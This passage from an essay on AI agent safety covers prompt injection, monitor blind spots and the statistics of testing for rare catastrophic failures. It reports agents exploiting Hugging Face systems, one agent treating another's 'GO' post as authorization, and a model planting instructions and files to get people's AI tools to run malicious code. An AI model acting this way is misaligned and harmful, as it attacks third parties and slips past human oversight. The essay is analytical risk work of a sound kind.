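The history of software security therefore applies directly to prompt injection. Like Paddy, the attacker needs only one wording that works, while the developer, like Brian, has to deal with all of them. A list of forbidden phrases would fail for the same reason as the filters in elspood's story.

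This kind of failure can be harder to fix than an ordinary vulnerability because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, but this usually lowers the success rate without bringing it to zero. If training cut the rate in the example from 10% to 0.1%, accidental leaks would become a hundred times rarer. An attacker who reached 10,000 agents would get files from about ten of them instead of 1,000, but could make up the difference by reaching a hundred times as many. An attacker targeting a single agent would need about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of success. Sending text costs very little, although a large number of attempts is easier to notice.

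Schneier and Raghavan wrote in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (July 2026) that AI systems had become much better at resisting prompt injection over the previous few years. They take this as a sign that agents can also learn to avoid harmful literal-mindedness, if someone measures it and companies compete to improve. The comparison is encouraging for accidents, where nobody is working against the improvement. But they give no figures for prompt injection, and a model that resists the attacks of 2023 may not resist new attacks by people who have studied its defenses.

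The Hugging Face incident also shows that agents could still too readily accept instructions from sources with no authority to give them. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. No outside attacker was involved, but one who could write to the board might have been able to prompt the same action. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents do not judge carefully enough whom they work with, and in August 2026 it was building training tasks to teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions.

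A second model that checks the first one's work can help, but text can mislead it too. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on records of its incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Mythos 5 was not trying to fool a monitor, but an attacker could write text to do that. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior in its tests.

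As with accidents, the most durable protection is to limit what the agent can do. An agent that reads strangers' emails but cannot send anything out cannot leak a file, whatever instructions the emails contain. Similarly, elspood spent years trying to eliminate whole classes of website vulnerability and found that roughly 80% of them had scalable solutions, usually ones that made it impossible for a developer to introduce the fault. But elspood doubted that AI researchers would accept such restrictions, and the owners of agents have the same reason to resist them, since an agent that can neither read strangers' text nor act on the outside world is not much use.

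### One company's accident and another's attack

In the British tests, an agent used prompt injection while searching for a solution. Mythos 5 planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and carry them out, and sent people files meant to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Although the agent was trying to gain access without any criminal directing it, anyone whose coding tool came across those instructions would have faced a real prompt injection.

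Such an event can therefore be an accident for one company and an attack on another. In July 2026, OpenAI had an accident because its own agents did something it did not want, though nobody had tampered with them. For Hugging Face, the same event was an attack, since the agents searched its systems for faults and exploited the ones they found. Schneier and Raghavan note that it looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group.

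A company that runs agents may be right to treat most of their failures as a reliability problem. Other organizations on the same network can't assume the same, because an outside agent may need to exploit a fault that their own customers would never trigger in order to finish its task. They also have little control over how often this happens. Hugging Face, for example, could repair its own servers, but only OpenAI could have withdrawn the impossible tasks.

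## What either record can say about rare catastrophes

If accidents by AI agents are a reliability problem, and agents improve with use as ordinary software did, the accidents people see most often should become rarer. This is less reassuring about an accident that has never happened, such as an agent shutting down a country's power grid, because nobody has had the chance to learn from it.

### The rule of three

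If an agent causes a catastrophe in a fraction *p* of its sessions, the probability that *n* sessions pass without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*pn*).

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, where *p* is the true failure rate. If the rate were above 3/*n*, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore use about 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure, and call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to set the number of test runs.

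After ten million sessions without a catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as three in ten million, at 95% confidence. At a billion sessions a year, that could mean 300 catastrophes a year. Lowering the upper bound to one a year would take three billion sessions without a catastrophe, or three years of use at that scale, and people would be exposed to the risk for all of that time.

The 300 is a ceiling rather than a forecast, since the same record is compatible with no catastrophes at all. But the ceiling can be too low if people start using agents differently. Suppose that only one session in a thousand gave the agent enough power to do serious damage. Then only 10,000 of the ten million sessions are informative, and the ceiling is three catastrophes per 10,000 such sessions. If owners later gave agents that much power in one session out of ten, the ceiling would rise from 300 catastrophes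 a year to 30,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of trials, some rates of harm are so low that a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety. For example, a model that causes a catastrophe once in ten million sessions will pass a test of 100,000 sessions 99% of the time. A perfectly safe model will always pass, so passing barely helps distinguish the two. More varied test questions don't remove this limit. If a model recognizes tests and behaves in one particular way during all of them, even combining many kinds of test may add little.

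### How long a test would take

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked what it would take to show that a program met such a requirement.

They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then

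*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Before the observer could give a program an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but nearly all of the final confidence then has to come from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which engineers want an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. They essentially have to believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

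A developer's past successes give only limited confidence in its next product. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all *n* of its previous uses, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%. An AI company could claim that figure only after establishing that its ten previous models were safe enough. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

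Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would also be very weak evidence of the failure rate.

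Butler and Finelli then checked whether reliability growth could shorten the wait. An earlier experiment had recorded how the failure rates of six programs fell as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended each trend until it reached the required level. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Agents are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. A million copies would complete ten billion hours in a little over a year, which would be expensive but is no longer absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy and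 could correctly recognize a failure. They also denied having set a universal limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

These doubts are serious for agents because a simulated company may not contain the forgotten access token that causes trouble in a real one, and the automatic check may miss a harmful action that looks like success. Even ten billion hours of testing in an unrepresentative simulation would establish very little about the risk in real use.

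### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by measuring how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even when the model nearly always answered it safely. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of queries and extended the trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

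The method used by Jones and colleagues avoids the limit set by the rule of three by assuming that the risk keeps following the same trend. It also requires the test queries and the later ones to come from the same source. It can therefore predict more extreme results from familiar kinds of request, but it gives no assurance about a kind of task that nobody has tried.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common ones. Suppose that one prompt in ten makes a model write a long answer, and one in ten of those makes it write a much longer one. If the pattern continued for six steps in total, a tester could estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million answer without trying a million prompts. The researchers used this approach to estimate the chance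 of extremely long answers with as few as 200 trials.

Answer length is an easy case because it has a natural scale, but deleting a test file and shutting down a power grid may not be points on the same scale. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, so those probabilities do not show how often the behavior would occur in real use.

Testing on real conversations avoids that problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports tests of this method on misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a model's release. Where a comparison with older tests was possible, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. But real conversations rarely contain the conditions for a catastrophe, so the method is less precise for catastrophes than for more common misbehavior.

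Security testers instead search for the failure on purpose, which is how the 27-year-old OpenBSD fault was found. Their searches can reveal a route to catastrophe so that developers can close it, but they can't show how often an agent would take that route by accident, because the testers deliberately choose unusual conditions.

### Why aircraft do better than their tests

The limits of testing seem to imply that flying should be terribly dangerous. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013), Bishop assumes that tests can show that a flight system fails catastrophically no more than once in 10,000 hours. If an airliner has 100 critical systems and the world's jets fly 50 million hours a year, failures at that rate would cause

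100 × 50,000,000 / 10,000 = 500,000

fatal accidents a year. The real number was around 40, from all causes, including pilot error.

The tests therefore could not rule out a rate at least 12,500 times higher than the real one. The ceiling of 300 catastrophes a year for agents might be just as far above the real number. But airlines had to fly the aircraft for years to establish how safe they were.

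Part of Bishop's explanation is that pilots and backup systems stop most dangerous failures from becoming accidents. Engineers also investigate the failures and repair the faults behind them. Let *a* be the chance that a dangerous failure causes an accident, and *f* the chance that engineers successfully repair the fault after a failure. Each fault then causes 1/*f* failures on average before it is gone. With *N* dangerous faults, the expected number of accidents over the whole life of the fleet is at most

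*Na*/*f*.

In Bishop's example, there is one dangerous fault, *f* is 10% and *a* is one in 1,000. The fault can be expected to cause about ten failures and 0.01 accidents, no matter how long the fleet flies. This assumes the fleet stays on the ground during each attempted repair. If it keeps flying for the three months a repair takes, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles, to 0.021.

These values are estimates for an imaginary aircraft, and Bishop acknowledges that the first passengers would face a higher risk than later ones. Still, the model explains how a product can turn out much safer than its tests could prove. That result depends on chances to make repairs, so it would be a mistake to assume the same of a machine whose first failure is a disaster.

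### When small failures warn of large ones

A small failure is a useful warning if someone can repair its cause before the same cause produces a catastrophe. If every failure has a chance *a* of being catastrophic, and otherwise a chance *f* of leading to a successful repair, the probability that a fault eventually causes a catastrophe is

*a*/(*a* + *f* − *af*).

| Chance that a failure is catastrophic | Eventual catastrophe if 10% of warnings lead to a repair | Eventual catastrophe if 90% do |
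|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 53% |
| Certain | 100% | 100% |

Careful repair makes a great difference as long as most failures are mild. It makes none when the first failure is always catastrophic.

Mild failures are most informative when they share a cause with severe ones. An agent that guesses which database it is deleting could make the same guess at a car rental company or a hospital. Railway introduced a 48-hour delay on deletions after the rental company lost its data, and that delay would also protect a hospital's database on the same service.

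Other failures can't occur until the agent has more power. While an agent only drafts payments, its record may show that it gets amounts wrong, but not that it would split a large payment in two to get around an approval limit. The first time it did so, it would be spending real money. A new setting can also make new failures possible, as it can for ordinary software.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations will discover dangerous tendencies in time because they test systems on less important work first. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions.

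This is a good argument about common misbehavior. But a robot that stole on one errand in ten million would probably pass the early tests, and its clean record would encourage its owners to trust it with more. By the rule of three, if an agent's new powers would let it do ten times as much damage, it needs ten times as many clean sessions to keep the same ceiling on expected losses. Those sessions also have to test how it would use the new powers, which ordinary work with the old ones may not do.

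People also have to act on the warnings. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay about disasters that a competent society would prevent, describes a programming mistake at OpenAI that reversed the reward signal during training. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the reversal trained the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. The essay raises the concern that institutions might ignore or play down much more serious warnings, even deaths.

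In Bishop's terms, the worry is that *f* will be low. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they test agents after the break-ins, but AISI had been slow to reconsider internet access.

### One model in many places

A common-mode failure occurs when many systems fail at once because they share a fault. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of wiping the company's database on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one company loses its database each day. The others hear about it and can take precautions.

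Now suppose that all the agents use the same model and fail together when a rare trigger reaches them. The average is still one lost database a day, but all 1,000 companies lose theirs on the same day, about once every 1,000 days. There is a 69% chance that no company will lose a database in the first year.

By the end of that quiet year, the companies would have 365,000 agent-days without an accident. Because the agents fail together, those days count as only 365 independent trials, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the daily risk at about one in 120. Treating each agent-day as a separate trial would wrongly lower that bound to about one in 120,000. Widespread use of one model can therefore produce an impressive safety record that provides very little evidence about the model's worst failure.

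The trigger might be a new error message from a popular cloud service, or an update to the model itself. A single update caused the CrowdStrike outage. When a developer replaces a model, all the agents that use it can change on the same day, unless the developer moves customers over in stages.

Agents don't always respond to a situation in the same way, which gives them some protection that identical conventional programs lack. If the trigger leads to a deletion in 1% of cases, a million agents would cause 10,000 deletions instead of a million. Companies also differ in the permissions they grant and the backups they keep. But 10,000 simultaneous requests for help could overwhelm the hosting companies that have to restore the data.

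Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident and favor decentralization. Decentralization would also help against attackers, since the worms that spread through Windows in the 2000s succeeded partly because so many computers had the same vulnerabilities.

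Using models from several companies should reduce the risk, though perhaps by less than expected. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Bishop cites studies suggesting that this kind of diversity reduces dangerous failures by a factor of no more than about 100. Rival AI models may have even more in common if their developers use similar data and training methods.

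A safeguard can also share the weaknesses of the agent it is meant to check. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a care robot whose three safety layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. If they failed independently, all three would fail together once in 2,500 cases. The paper instead assumes one in 250, because layers that rely on the same language model can make related mistakes. The numbers are invented, but they show how easily someone could overestimate the protection tenfold. A layer based on the physics of the robot's movements would be more independent than another language model.

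### A failure with no second chance

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, argue that this way of learning from failures will not work for a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. When today's specialized systems fail, the harm is limited and their developers can try again. But a single failure of a superintelligent system might be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. It would therefore be a bad idea to release such a system to selected users and wait for their bug reports, as software companies do with their products.

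They also claim that every security system eventually fails. That would be true if the risk stayed constant, but not if it fell quickly enough. If a system has a 1% chance of failing in its first year and that chance halves every year, it has only about a 2% chance of ever failing. Bishop's aircraft have a small total risk for a similar reason. The claim about recovery is much harder to answer, because Bishop's result depends on people surviving the early failures and repairing their causes. No software record can show how often a superintelligent system's first serious failure would be unrecoverable.

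An AI might cause a catastrophe by accident without being superintelligent. Some people on online forums worry about an AI skilled enough to alter a dangerous organism or design a more powerful successor, but wrongly confident that the result will be safe. Others reply that an AI capable of such difficult work would already have learned to correct its overconfidence. This reply is convincing where mistakes show up quickly, as they often do in programming, but weaker for an action nobody has tried, because the AI would have had no similar mistakes to learn from.

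Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to prevent many accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with better safety records have done better commercially. Waymo, which they consider the safest, became the leader, while Cruise lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving division. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports Waymo's own figures of 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, which peer-reviewed studies broadly support.

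This is strong evidence that a company can make an AI system safer when accidents are frequent enough to count and easy to trace to their cause. It is much weaker evidence about a fault that could make every car in a fleet fail at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that social media turned out differently. The harm was hard to attribute to a particular product, so companies had less reason to prevent it.

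Narayanan and Kapoor reject precise estimates of catastrophic risk from AI because no useful reference class exists for it. They instead recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a company can keep a backup out of its agents' reach even if it doesn't know how likely a deletion is. In Bishop's model, the backup lowers *a* even for faults that nobody has found. It might not help against the system that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker fear, which could perhaps find a way to reach the backup too.
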